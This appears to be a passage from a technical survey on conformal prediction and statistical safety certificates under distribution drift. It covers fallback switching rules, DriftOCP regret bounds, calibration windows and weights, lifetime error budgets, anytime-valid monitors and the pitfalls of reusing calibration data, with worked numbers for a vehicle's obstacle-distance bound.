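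Assuming too little drift is much more dangerous than assuming too much. Deng simulated actions whose risk was 5% above the limit and recorded the highest rate of wrong authorisation under each assumption. The rate was 4% when the system allowed for the true amount of drift, 61% when it allowed for half, and nearly 100% when it allowed for none. Allowing for one and a half times the true drift cut the rate below 0.1%, but also reduced the average chance of authorising a safe action from 29.5% to 1.2%.

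Past data may not provide a usable drift rate. When Deng tried to estimate one from earlier audits, the typical estimate for approvals was 8 to 16 times the entire risk limit because there were too few audits. Choosing the rate is therefore a judgement, like choosing how large a distribution shift a wider bound should allow for.

Known changes can end a certificate at once. In the question-answering service of Dubey and Huo, each component can attach a digest, a short fingerprint of its current version, to every message. The service compares these digests with those recorded when it issued the certificate, so it detects a declared change before its next answer. The vehicle could do the same with its software version and the measured angle of its camera. These checks would miss drift that leaves the recorded values unchanged.

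### Leaving the fallback

A system that leaves its fallback at the first opportunity may soon need it again. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022) simulates a learned controller with a fallback that takes over when the system's state exceeds a limit. When the learned controller resumed as soon as the state dropped below the limit, the state oscillated around the limit. With a minimum stay of 30 steps in the fallback, known as a dwell time, the system became stable after a single switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a looser rule, the average dwell time, which permits an occasional quick switch if switches are far enough apart on average.

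Another remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for leaving the fallback stricter than the condition for entering it. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, returns control to the advanced controller only from a smaller, "safer" set of states, so that the advanced controller keeps control for at least one checking interval. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) shrinks the region in which control can return by a fixed ratio and treats the reduction as a formal safety margin.

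*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a heuristic return rule, on the grounds that the rule does not affect safety. That is correct for a Simplex architecture, because the switch keeps checking the measured state and can correct a premature return at the next step. The return rule does affect safety when the guarantee is statistical. If a vehicle leaves its fallback with a bad error bound, the controller relies on that bound until the monitor raises another alarm, which may take dozens of measurements.

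Rules from control engineering can fail when used as statistical evidence. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the complex controller of an autonomous vehicle can resume control after it has behaved safely for a fixed number of control periods. Suppose the camera's engineers copied this rule and waited for 29 measurements in a row without a miss. A certificate requires at least 29 measurements, but a planned test fixes in advance which ones count. This rule lets the engineers start again after every miss, so even if the true miss rate is 10%, a run of 29 will turn up after about 200 measurements on average, and the vehicle will then return to service.

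Hysteresis reduces switching but doesn't rule out unjustified exits from the fallback. Suppose the vehicle checks its misses in batches of 100, and its true miss rate is exactly 10%. If it leaves the fallback after a batch with fewer than ten misses and re-enters after one with ten or more, it will switch after about half of the batches. If it leaves only after four or fewer misses and re-enters after 15 or more, each batch in the fallback has a 2.4% chance of triggering an exit, and each batch in normal operation has a 7% chance of triggering a return. Over 20 batches in the fallback, the chance of at least one unjustified exit is still 38%. The engineers have to divide their allowance for error among the attempts or use an anytime-valid test.

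A minimum stay in the fallback helps by limiting how often the vehicle can try to leave it. If the vehicle may try only once a week, it makes at most 52 attempts in a year. Dividing a 5% allowance equally among those attempts raises the smallest sample that can certify a 10% miss rate from 29 measurements to 66. The stay provides no evidence that the change has ended, because a parked vehicle collects no relevant measurements.

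Measures of recovery can also favour early exits. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a drift until the system's risk is at or below its safety threshold. A system whose risk dips below the threshold once and then rises again gets a good score. A system whose risk rises gradually has a recovery time of zero, because it is still safe at the first step. The paper also counts the steps on which the risk is too high, which reveals both cases.

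A minimum stay is safe only in the fallback, where staying longer loses time but doesn't weaken the guarantee. A minimum stay in normal operation would also reduce switching, but the vehicle would have to ignore any alarm during that period and keep relying on a bound that may have failed. The vehicle should therefore be able to enter its fallback at any moment, and only its exit should be delayed.

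## What can be promised if changes keep coming?

A vehicle that has just left its fallback may soon have to go back, because conditions can change again at any time. Suppose changes arrive every L measurements, and each one leaves the vehicle without a valid guarantee for D measurements. The guarantee is then in force for at most a share

1 − D/L

of the time. False alarms reduce the share further.

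D includes the delay before the alarm and the time spent collecting fresh data. If the alarm takes 88 measurements and the engineers then calibrate on 100 new ones, D is 188. The guarantee is then in force about 94% of the time if changes come every 3,000 measurements (50 hours of driving at one measurement a minute), but only 6% of the time if they come every 200. Calibrating on 1,000 new measurements would give a tighter bound, but the guarantee would be in force 64% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

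The guarantee is in force more of the time when changes are irregular than when they are evenly spaced, because a few long gaps between changes provide most of the guaranteed time. If changes come at random with the same average spacing L, the guarantee is in force whenever no change has occurred in the last D measurements. The probability of that is e^(−D/L), or 39% in the case with frequent changes.

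When L is not much larger than D, the operator needs a guarantee that doesn't lapse at every change. Such guarantees exist, but they apply to averages over time.

### A guarantee on the long-run average

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after every measurement. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, write the rule as

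new threshold = old threshold + η(miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With η = 0.1 metres and α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 9 centimetres, and every other measurement lowers it by 1 centimetre.

Over T measurements with M misses, these adjustments add up to η(M − αT). The observed miss rate M/T therefore differs from α by the total change in the threshold divided by ηT. If the threshold ends within 5 metres of where it started, the miss rate is within 5 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 measurements, and within half a percentage point after 10,000. This holds however the data change, as long as the errors are bounded, which keeps the threshold bounded too.

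The average can hide long periods of poor coverage. A vehicle with 80% coverage at night and 100% by day averages 90% if it drives equally often in both. Liang and colleagues give a more extreme example, a procedure that ignores the data and has exactly 90% long-run coverage, although all its prediction sets are useless. With probability 0.9 it returns every possible distance, so the controller has to assume that the obstacle could be anywhere. With probability 0.1 it returns an empty set, which is always wrong.

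Liang and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, which they call regret:

the sum over all steps t of the average of |cₜ − (1 − α)|.

Here cₜ is the true coverage, at step t, of the threshold in use. Too little coverage at night can't cancel too much during the day. The vehicle with 80% and 100% coverage has a regret of 0.1 per step, and the procedure that ignores the data has 0.18. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average gap shrinks towards zero, so the long-run average coverage is also correct.

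The measure treats excess coverage as an error, just like a shortfall. That is debatable for a braking controller, because excess coverage slows the vehicle while a shortfall can cause a crash. A vehicle that always used an infinite bound would never miss, but its regret would still be 0.1 per step.

### DriftOCP: recalibrating in rounds

Liang and colleagues propose an algorithm called DriftOCP, which keeps this regret low without knowing when or how the data will change. It works as follows:

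1. It divides time into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 steps and so on, each three times as long as the one before.
2. At the start of a round, it sets the threshold so that about a share α of the previous round's scores exceed it. It keeps this threshold for the whole round.
3. After each new score, it scans every stretch of data that starts within the round and ends at the present step. For a stretch of m steps, it takes the difference between the number of misses and the expected number, αm, and divides it by √m.
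4. If the result exceeds a limit σ for any stretch, whether from too many misses or too few, the algorithm discards its calibration set and starts again with a round of three steps. It uses the old threshold for those three steps.

Dividing by √m allows for chance, since random variation in the number of misses grows in proportion to √m. The scan covers every starting point because drift can go back and forth. If one stretch has 50 misses too few and the next has 50 too many, the total for the round looks normal, but a count that starts at the second stretch shows the excess.

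DriftOCP has no suspension. After a reset, its second round relies on only three scores, and if the threshold is the largest of them, average coverage is 75%. Certifying a 10% miss rate takes 29 scores, and the calibration set first exceeds that number in the fifth round, which starts 120 steps after the reset. Until then, the algorithm allows poor coverage and counts it as regret. A braking controller would still need a fallback for those early rounds.

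### How small can the gap become?

If the distribution changes abruptly N times in T steps, the regret of DriftOCP is at most of the order of

√((N + 1)T),

apart from logarithmic factors. A rough calculation explains this form. With m scores since the last change, the coverage of a threshold is typically off by about 1/√m. Over a stretch of ℓ steps without a change, these gaps add up to the order of √ℓ. With N + 1 stretches of T/(N + 1) steps each, the total is of the order of √((N + 1)T).

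For gradual drift, the bound is of the order of

√T + K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

K is the total drift. At each step, it adds the largest change in the probability that a score stays below any given value.

Liang and colleagues also prove that any method that sets its threshold from past scores, even a randomized one, has a regret of at least these orders on some sequence of distributions. No such method can therefore improve on DriftOCP by more than constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case.

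If a change comes every L steps, N is about T/L, and the lower bound implies an average gap per step of the order of 1/√L, however long the vehicle drives. Ignoring constants, the gap is about 2 percentage points for changes every 3,000 measurements and 7 points for changes every 200. For changes every 100 measurements it is 10 points, which is no better than an infinite bound.

These results assume independent measurements and a model trained on separate data. A second version, DriftOCP-full, lets the model keep learning from the stream. Its regret bounds are similar if no single training example can change the model's predictions much. In simulations with two abrupt changes in the inputs, a continually updated linear model kept coverage near 90% and gave narrower intervals than a fixed one trained on 100 observations.

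### Checking the constants

The upper bounds describe how regret grows, and they leave out constants that matter a great deal at the scale of one vehicle. The theorem sets the limit for the scan at

σ = 24 √(ln(4τ)),

where τ is the step at which the current round starts. If no reset has occurred, the seventh round starts at step 1,093 and lasts 2,187 steps, and σ is about 69.5. After m misses in a row, the scan gives 0.9m/√m, or 0.9√m. Exceeding the limit would take about 5,960 consecutive misses, but the round has only 2,187 steps. Even if every error exceeded the threshold, DriftOCP could not reset in this round.

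At α = 0.1, a reset first becomes possible in the ninth round, which starts at step 9,841, after 164 hours of driving. It would then take about 7,500 misses in a row. A threshold that had become far too high could not cause a reset before step 797,161, because each measurement without a miss moves the count by only 0.1.

All of this is consistent with the theorem, because DriftOCP still sets a new threshold at the start of each round and the bound concerns growth over very long periods. But the theorem doesn't give the vehicle's engineers a usable limit on the coverage gap.

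The experiments used a much lower limit of 4, which the theorem doesn't cover. With that limit, 20 misses in a row are enough to trigger a reset. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 25%, as on the night route, a reset takes roughly 700 measurements. Liang and colleagues also required at least ten measurements before a reset, but this has no effect at α = 0.1, since fewer than 20 measurements can never exceed the limit.

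Four simulations of 10,000 steps each compared DriftOCP with adaptive conformal inference at a target coverage of 90%. In one, the noise jumped twice, from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2 and then to 3.5. In two others, the mean or the noise changed gradually, and in the last nothing changed. Adaptive conformal inference with a large step size adjusted quickly, but its threshold was unstable even when the data were stable. With a small step size it was steadier but lagged behind the changes. The best step size differed between simulations, and an operator would not know it in advance. DriftOCP used the same settings throughout, and its regret was comparable to that of the best step size in each simulation. The practical evidence for DriftOCP is therefore better than its constants suggest, though it comes from simulated, independent data.

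### How long should the window be under slow drift?

If a loose camera mount sags a little every day, there is no changepoint after which all the data are suitable for calibration. The engineers can instead recalibrate continually on a window of the most recent scores. A long window includes stale scores, but a short one gives a noisy threshold.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, bound the coverage error by the sum of a term for staleness and a term for noise. Suppose the coverage of any fixed threshold changes by at most Δ per measurement. The scores in a window of k measurements are k/2 measurements old on average, so staleness can shift coverage by about kΔ/2. The noise is about √(α(1 − α)/k). The sum of the two is smallest at

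k = (√(α(1 − α))/Δ)^(2/3).

If coverage can drift by one percentage point per 100 measurements, Δ is 0.0001. For α = 0.1, the best window is 208 measurements long. Staleness then adds about 1 point of error, and noise adds about 2. (The bound in the paper uses the age of the oldest score instead of the average age, which changes only the constants.) The best length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error to Δ^(1/3). If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long, but the error only halves.

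Collecting data for longer doesn't reduce this error, because the extra scores are too old to help. Only slower drift or more measurements per hour would reduce it. The result also agrees with the regret bound for gradual drift. If the total drift K is ΔT, then K^(1/3) T^(2/3) equals Δ^(1/3) T, which is an average gap of order Δ^(1/3) per step.

The engineers rarely know Δ, so Han and colleagues' method chooses the window from the data. It computes a threshold for every possible window length and tests it on each shorter, more recent window. If a threshold from 1,000 scores covers only 75% of the latest 100, and the shortfall is too large to be due to chance, the longer window is probably stale. The method picks the length with the smallest sum of estimated staleness and noise. With high probability, its coverage error is within constant and logarithmic factors of the best window's error.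 After an abrupt change, it does about as well as it would if the engineers knew the changepoint, and it needs no separate alarm.

The method was tested on 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai from 2008 to 2023, with a target coverage of 90%. Its coverage was off by 3.1 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on how much data was used to train the price model. A fixed window of 16 weeks did slightly better, at about 3.0 points, but nobody would have known beforehand to choose 16 weeks. Using the whole history gave errors of 3.6 to 6.2 points.

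### Weights instead of a window

The recency weights described earlier shrink by a factor ρ per measurement, which avoids a sharp cutoff. For independent data, Barber and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between the old distributions and the present one. With ρ = 0.99, the weighted average age is about 100 measurements, so if the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation per measurement, average coverage falls by at most about two percentage points. On a record of Australian electricity use, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed near it.

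Barber and colleagues leave the best choice of weights open, but the calculation for windows gives a rule of thumb. A factor of ρ gives an effective sample size of about 2/(1 − ρ) and an average age of about 1/(1 − ρ), which match those of a plain window of 2/(1 − ρ) measurements. For drift of one percentage point per 100 measurements, the best window is 208 measurements, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.99. For drift eight times slower, the factor should be about 0.998.

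Han and colleagues report that their adaptive window clearly outperforms recency weights, but their comparison is probably not a fair test of the weights. Their results for weights with a decay factor of 0.99 are almost identical to those for the whole history, which is implausible because such weights fade quickly and the data are changing.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the weights to losses other than a miss. *Optimal Spatio-Temporal Decoupling for Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines weights for recency with weights for similarity to the present input, and finds that similarity is more useful when drift is rapid. This makes sense for a vehicle that keeps entering and leaving tunnels, because inside a tunnel, errors from the previous tunnel are more relevant than errors from the open road a minute ago.

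*OmniST* (2026), a forecasting method for networks of sensors, combines a rolling window with adaptive conformal inference. The window follows changes in the size of the errors, and the adaptive step corrects any remaining bias in coverage. The combination kept coverage at its target most reliably over time, but its intervals were wider. Its formal guarantee still applies only to average coverage over the long run.

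Guaranteeing a specific level of current coverage requires a limit on the drift, as it does with an expiring certificate. The adaptive window method chooses a good window length without such a limit, but its theorem only compares the result with the best possible window. If the drift is fast, even the best window may have poor coverage.

### When recalibration causes the next change

Changes can also come from within the system, because a new bound can change the data, as in graded restoration. If the engineers raise the vehicle's error bound from 0.8 to 1.4 metres, the controller brakes earlier, and the camera sees obstacles from farther away, where its errors may be larger. The next recalibration then changes the driving again.

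*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) addresses this problem for teams of robots. Each robot plans with a safety margin, and changing one robot type's margin can alter the paths of all the others. The method, MA-ICP, holds the margins fixed for a batch of missions and records one score per robot type for each mission. Robots within a mission can therefore influence one another without making the calibration data dependent.

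The method then assumes a limit κ on how sensitive the scores are to the margin. For a single type of robot, a change of one unit in the margin can raise the score of the same mission by at most κ units. If q is the threshold from the latest batch, the new margin r has to satisfy

r ≥ q + κ |r − old margin|.

The extra term covers any increase in errors that changing the margin could cause. Suppose the old margin is 1.4 metres, the latest batch gives a threshold of 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5. The smallest permitted margin is then 1.0 metre, because lowering the margin by 0.4 metres could add 0.2 metres to the errors. If later batches keep giving 0.8 metres, the margin approaches that value over several updates. With κ = 10, the first update would lower the margin only to 1.35 metres.

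Raising the margin is harder. If the latest threshold is 1.6 metres and κ is 0.5, the new margin has to be 1.8 metres. If κ is 1 or more, every increase in the margin could raise the errors by at least as much, so no larger margin satisfies the condition. MA-ICP then returns to an initial margin that Cherenson and Panagou assume to be safe without proving it.

In one simulation, teams of three ground robots and three drones kept a formation while avoiding obstacles. The researchers updated the margins ten times, using 300 missions each time, and aimed for 90% coverage with 90% confidence at every update. The margins shrank, and coverage stayed above 90% for both types of robot. When they set κ to zero, coverage fell below the target after the first update and more robots collided with obstacles. When they calibrated each robot separately, coverage for the drones fell below the target after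 the fifth update, because this method ignored the effect of the other robots' margins.

The main difficulty is finding κ. Cherenson and Panagou derived it from the equations of motion for a third task, in which drones carried a shared load. For the formation task, they state values of 9.4 and 10.3 without deriving them. A vehicle with a neural network in busy traffic would be much harder to analyse. The confidence level also applies to each update separately, so the chance of at least one bad margin grows with the number of updates.

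### Changing the score itself

A recalibration may also replace the nonconformity score. If the engineers switch from the error in metres to the error as a percentage of the distance, a threshold of 0.8 metres has no meaning under the new score. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) calls the resulting jump in coverage a "coverage shock".

AdaptNC predicts regions for positions in a plane and regularly changes their shape to fit recent errors more tightly. Between these updates, it adjusts the threshold with several copies of adaptive conformal inference that use different step sizes, and it gives more weight to copies that have performed well recently. These weights also indicate how fast the data are changing, so AdaptNC uses them to set how quickly it discounts old data when fitting a new shape.

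After each change of shape, AdaptNC recomputes the scores of a window of recent observations under the new shape. It then restarts the threshold adjustment and runs it over those scores. This lets AdaptNC base the new threshold on the new score without waiting for new measurements.

Tumu and colleagues tested this in three simulations of 6,000 steps, with a target coverage of 90%. A robot located itself from Wi-Fi signals, agents in a shared space gradually began to avoid one another from farther away, and a drone's motors slowly lost power. The table gives coverage and the average area of the regions that contained the true position:

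| Task | Fixed score | Changing score, no replay | Changing score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi location | 92.0%, 43.1 m² | 95.5%, 43.1 m² | 90.7%, 30.8 m² |
| Shared space | 73.5%, 18.2 m² | 85.7%, 21.0 m² | 90.0%, 13.1 m² |
| Failing motors | 89.7%, 0.46 m² | 79.6%, 0.11 m² | 90.2%, 0.05 m² |

Replay improved both coverage and area in all three tasks. In the motor task it also made coverage steadier, reducing its standard deviation over windows of 100 steps from 24 percentage points to 9.

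The formal guarantee is again a long-run average, and it assumes that the distribution eventually settles down. The simulated robots also moved without regard to the predicted regions, so a new region could not change their behaviour. Replay works for the vehicle if the engineers have stored the old estimates and true distances, because they can recompute any score from those. But, like data recorded in shadow mode, the stored images don't reflect how the new bound would change the driving. The engineers therefore still need a limit like κ or measurements taken with the new bound in use.

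## Does a guarantee recalibrated many times still mean anything?

A vehicle that drives 14 hours a day and has to recalibrate every 50 hours of driving gets its hundredth certificate in about a year. If each certificate independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong is 23% after five certificates, 64% after twenty, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, after a hundred.

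A wrong certificate is less alarming than it sounds, because it usually understates the miss rate only slightly. A threshold set at the 96th smallest of 100 errors has a 2.4% chance of missing more than 10% of the time, but only a 0.5% chance of missing more than 12%. The vehicle also relies on only one certificate at a time. Some operators could accept a slightly wrong bound in one of every twenty periods between recalibrations.

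The larger problem is that operators act only on the tests that pass. Suppose a threshold has a true miss rate of exactly 10%, and engineers test it every week on 29 new measurements, certifying a miss rate below 10% if there are no misses. Each test has a 4.7% chance of producing a wrong certificate. Over 52 weekly tests, the chance of at least one wrong certificate is 92%, and the engineers will put the vehicle back into service because of that one result.

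### One error budget for every attempt

The remedy is to fix a total error probability δ for the whole life of the system and divide it among all attempts. If the engineers know that they will make at most 100 attempts, each can have δ/100. If they can't set a limit, attempt number r can have

6δ/(π²r²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so these shares never add up to more than δ. The probability that at least one certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, even if the attempts depend on one another.

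With δ = 0.025, the first attempt has an error probability of 1.5%, and certifying a 10% miss rate takes 40 examples without a miss. The hundredth attempt has an error probability of 0.00015% and takes 128 examples. The number of examples needed per attempt grows with the logarithm of the attempt number, so the thousandth attempt takes about 44 more than the hundredth. With a fixed limit of 100 attempts, each would take 79 examples. The open-ended schedule needs fewer examples than this for each of the first seven attempts, but over all hundred it takes about 10,900 instead of 7,900.

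If the sample size stays the same, the certified bound becomes looser instead. Dubey and Huo calculate this for thresholds that aim for a 10% miss rate, again with δ = 0.025:

| Attempt | Examples to certify 10%, no misses | Bound certified by 100 examples | Bound certified by 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 71 | 21.8% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 97 | 25.1% | 14.1% |
| 100 | 128 | 28.6% | 15.0% |

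An operator who expects to recalibrate many times should therefore use large calibration sets from the start. With only 100 examples, the certified bound is twice the target by the third attempt.

### Rules for a system that keeps changing

Dubey and Huo build this budget into a protocol for a question-answering service. Several computers, each with its own private documents, use the same language model to score a list of possible answers. A central computer combines the scores and returns every answer whose score is within a threshold. A miss occurs when the returned set omits the correct answer. The operator may replace the model, the documents, the search method or the threshold at any time, including in response to recent misses.

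The protocol has four rules:

1. Choose the next configuration first, and only then draw the data to calibrate it.
2. Charge every calibration attempt to the total budget δ_cal, including attempts whose results the operator discards.
3. Fix the configuration, the threshold, the certified bound and the monitor's bet before each question arrives.
4. Run one evidence process across all configurations and never reset it.

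The evidence process is a running bet that the service's miss rate exceeds its certified bound b. After each question, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(M − b), where M is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. With b = 0.175 and λ = 1, a miss multiplies the capital by 1.825, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.825. If the true miss rate is 17.5%, these factors average exactly 1. When the service changes its configuration, b changes but the capital carries over.

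The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/δ_e, where δ_e is a second budget for false alarms. If every configuration with a correct certificate stays within its bound, the theorem states that

P(the capital ever reaches 1/δ_e) ≤ δ_e + δ_cal.

This holds for any number of changes, including changes prompted by earlier misses. If each budget is 0.025, the alarm level is 40 and the total probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

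The proof can't assume that all certificates are correct and then treat every bet as fair. Suppose the first question has a 5% chance of a miss, exactly its bound. The operator keeps the configuration after a miss and otherwise replaces it with one whose certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong. Among the histories in which every certificate is correct, the first question is a miss in 5.25% of cases, because a history without a miss includes an extra certificate that could have failed. That is above the bound, so the bet on that question is no longer fair. Dubey and Huo avoid this by setting the gambler's capital to zero in the proof as soon as a wrong certificate comes into use. This modified capital reaches 1/δ_e with probability at most δ_e, and wrong certificates add at most δ_cal.

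The simulations also show that the guarantees can fail when an operator breaks a rule. When each of 100 recalibrations used the full 5% error allowance, at least one certificate was wrong in 99.2% of runs. When the operator chose the bound after seeing the outcome, the monitor raised false alarms in 15% of runs, against a limit of 5%.

Frequent resets leave too little time for evidence to build up, which is the case for never resetting it. In one test, the configuration changed every 100 questions and the miss rate rose to four percentage points above the certified bound. A process that never reset detected this in 99.9% of runs. Processes that restarted at each change and split the false-alarm budget across restarts detected it in 0.6% or 4.5% of runs, depending on how they split the budget. Restarting was sometimes faster, mostly when the miss rate rose exactly at a restart. Detection also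 depends on the betting method. When one method set its stakes from the whole history and misses stayed well below the bound, its stakes fell almost to zero. After 50,000 questions like this, it failed to detect a later rise in any run. Dubey and Huo therefore recommend a mixture that keeps starting new bets.

### What the experiments found

The main test replayed stored scores from a small Qwen2.5 language model on multiple-choice questions with ten options. With a total budget of 5%, all 210 runs with a harmful shift led to an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 harmless or unshifted runs did. The runs are not fully independent, because the shifted ones replay 70 combinations of subject and data split six times each. No combination had a miss rate between 0.6 and 2.3 points above its bound, where detection is difficult. In a later study with fresh questions, detection was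 rare just above the bound and nearly certain more than four points above it.

The returned sets contained 8.6 of the ten options on average, so the service would have been almost useless even though its monitor worked. With a larger model on another benchmark, the sets contained about 2.5 of eight options at 90% coverage.

In the model swap described earlier, calibrating on the old model's scores gave a miss rate of 16.4%, compared with 9.9% after fresh calibration, because the new model is weaker and gives correct answers higher nonconformity scores. In one set of runs, the new model needed a threshold of about 5.6, but the old model's scores gave 4.9. When the stronger model replaced the weaker one instead, the old threshold was too loose and the miss rate fell to 5.4%. That low rate was luck, because nothing in the procedure controlled it.

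Labelling is the main burden of repeated recalibration. In simulations with 70 to 130 recalibrations over 100,000 questions, using a separate calibration set of 1,000 each time meant labelling 70,000 to 130,000 extra questions. The monitor already needs correct answers for the questions it bets on, so an operator can reuse those labelled questions for calibration. Over 20 changes, this reduced the extra labels from 21,000 to 1,000. The vehicle could also reuse its measurements if its radar already measures true distances for the monitor. Otherwise, collecting a hundred calibration sets of 1,000 would take about 1,670 hours of driving at one measurement a minute.

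### After the alarm

Dubey and Huo explicitly exclude recovery after an alarm from their guarantee. The operator may then choose and calibrate a new configuration, but the theorem does not show that this restores coverage.

The error budget δ_cal covers only the chance of an unlucky calibration sample. Each certificate also requires that the scores it covers come from the same distribution as its calibration data. If the snow melts while the engineers are calibrating, the certificate can be correct for the calibration data but wrong for the road, and no share of δ_cal accounts for that. The engineers still have to decide which data belong to the new distribution and whether the change has ended. If conditions may drift, the certificate also needs an expiry date.

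The monitor also can't be reused after an alarm, because its capital has already passed the alarm level. A second alarm needs a new process with its own share of δ_e. If the engineers divide a δ_e of 0.025 by the same schedule as the certificates, the first alarm level is 66, the second 263 and the tenth about 6,600. Capital grows exponentially under a persistent excess of misses, so the tenth alarm takes only about twice as long as the first. But the engineers have to plan this division from the beginning, because giving all of δ_e to the first alarm leaves none for a second.

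A monitor that tests against the certified bound will not raise an alarm for a miss rate below it. If the bound certified from 100 examples is 17.5%, the miss rate can rise from 10% to 17% without an alarm. The monitor is working correctly, but a braking controller designed for a 10% miss rate would need a tighter certificate.

### Passing unused error to later tests

An operator can make the budget cover more attempts when each attempt is a test that a proposed change either passes or fails. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this with Dejavu, a method that decides whether a controller trained in simulation may replace one that already operates safely in the real environment.

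Dejavu tests the new controller before letting it act. It estimates the new controller's expected cost, such as the time a robot would spend in hazardous areas, from recorded runs of the old controller. It weights the costs in each run by how much more or less likely the new controller would have been than the old one to choose the same actions. These weights are likelihood ratios for actions, like the ones for images in reweighted calibration. The new controller passes when an anytime-valid upper bound on its expected cost falls below a fixed limit.

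After a test passes, its error allowance can be reused for the next test. If the pass was correct, the allowance wasn't needed. If it was wrong, an unsafe controller is already in use, and the guarantee already accounts for that failure. The allowance can't be reused after a failed test, because the rejected controller may have been unsafe and had a real chance of passing.

Dejavu divides a total error probability α among groups of tests, where the tests in each group compare candidates against the same old controller. The first group receives α/2, the second α/6, the third α/12 and so on. Part of each group's share goes to its first test, and the rest stays in reserve in case the candidate fails. With α = 7.5%, as in the experiments, the first test has an error probability of 1.9%. If every candidate passes, the next two tests have 2.7% and 3.2%, and later ones approach 4.8%. If the first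 candidate fails, the next two tests have only 0.9% and 0.3%.

The vehicle's engineers could apply the same rule to thresholds that they propose in advance. With a total error budget of 2.5% and every attempt passing, certifying a miss rate of at most 10% from examples with no misses would take 49 examples at the first attempt and 40 at the hundredth. Under the ordinary schedule, it would take 40 at the first and 128 at the hundredth. Dubey and Huo's certificates can't save error allowance this way. They report whatever bound the data support, so there is no test to pass or fail, and each certificate always uses its full allowance.

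After a refusal, Dejavu also tests the next candidate on the same recorded runs, collecting more only if needed. Once a candidate passes, Dejavu discards the recordings because they come from a controller no longer in use.

The lifetime guarantee is that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller is at most α plus the probability that the initial controller was unsafe. It requires several assumptions:

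- Costs have a known upper limit.
- The ratio between the new and old controllers' action probabilities, multiplied over a run, has a known upper limit.
- Nobody trains or chooses a candidate using the current controller's recordings or its test results.
- The recorded runs are independent and the real environment does not change.

The third assumption is easy to break. If an engineer sees that a candidate narrowly failed and adjusts the next one accordingly, the next candidate depends on the test results.

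Tangri and Calliess ran 20 training runs on each of three simulated tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot avoiding hazards on its way to a goal, and a small frozen lake with dangerous tiles. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic in each task. Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An earlier method with a similar test was also safe but hardly improved its controller. A method that learned directly in the real environment earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit.

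They name sample efficiency as the main weakness. The experiments allowed ten million steps of real operation on two of the tasks and one million on the third. For a vehicle after an alarm, the assumption that the environment doesn't change is a more serious problem. Once snow has fallen, recordings from dry roads no longer show how either controller would perform, and the old controller may no longer be safe.

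### When can calibration data be used again?

Using the same certificate for a long time doesn't increase its error probability, as long as the configuration and the data stay the same. The engineers can compute several models' scores on the same calibration set if they list the models beforehand and divide the error probability among them. For 20 models and a total error probability of 5%, certifying a miss rate of at most 10% takes 57 measurements without a miss, compared with 29 for a single model.

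Using the same calibration set to choose the best model and then set its threshold in the usual way invalidates the guarantee. Dubey and Huo simulated this with equally good candidates and a target miss rate of 10%. The selected candidate's miss rate averaged 12.5% with five candidates and 15.9% with a hundred. Calibrating the selected candidate on fresh data kept its miss rate at 10%.

Data reuse can fail even without any choice between models. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions with several stages, where only the cases that pass one stage are relevant to the next. Its counterexample uses 40 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first stage should accept the smaller half of all numbers, and the second should accept the larger half of the numbers that pass the first, so a new number should pass both with probability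 at least 1/4.

With 40 calibration numbers, the first threshold is the 21st smallest. If the 21 numbers up to and including that threshold go on to the second stage, the second threshold is the 11th smallest. A new number passes both stages if it lands between the 11th and the 21st. It is equally likely to land in any of the 41 gaps left by the 40 calibration numbers, and ten of these gaps lie between the two thresholds. Its probability of passing both stages is therefore 10/41, or 24.4%, instead of at least 25%.

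The cause is the 21st number, which set the first threshold and then stayed in the sample. No new number set a threshold, so the old and new numbers are no longer exchangeable. Keeping only the numbers strictly below the first threshold leaves 20, makes the second threshold the 10th smallest, and gives a probability of 11/41, or 26.8%. Yang and colleagues prove that this stricter rule is always valid if the scores were fixed beforehand. Without the rule, the error is small, on the order of one divided by the number of calibration cases.

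The damage can be much larger when the engineers refit the model to calibration data between stages. The refitted model may give the reused cases unusually small errors, and in the worst case each one lowers the threshold's rank among the fresh scores by one. Suppose a calibration set has 100 fresh cases and 50 that helped refit the model. The ordinary 90% threshold is the 136th smallest of the 150 scores, but it may be only the 86th smallest fresh score, so coverage could be as low as 86/101, or 85%. The 141st smallest score would be a safe threshold, found by assuming that all 50 reused scores are small and calibrating on the fresh ones. If every case was reused, only an infinite threshold is safe.

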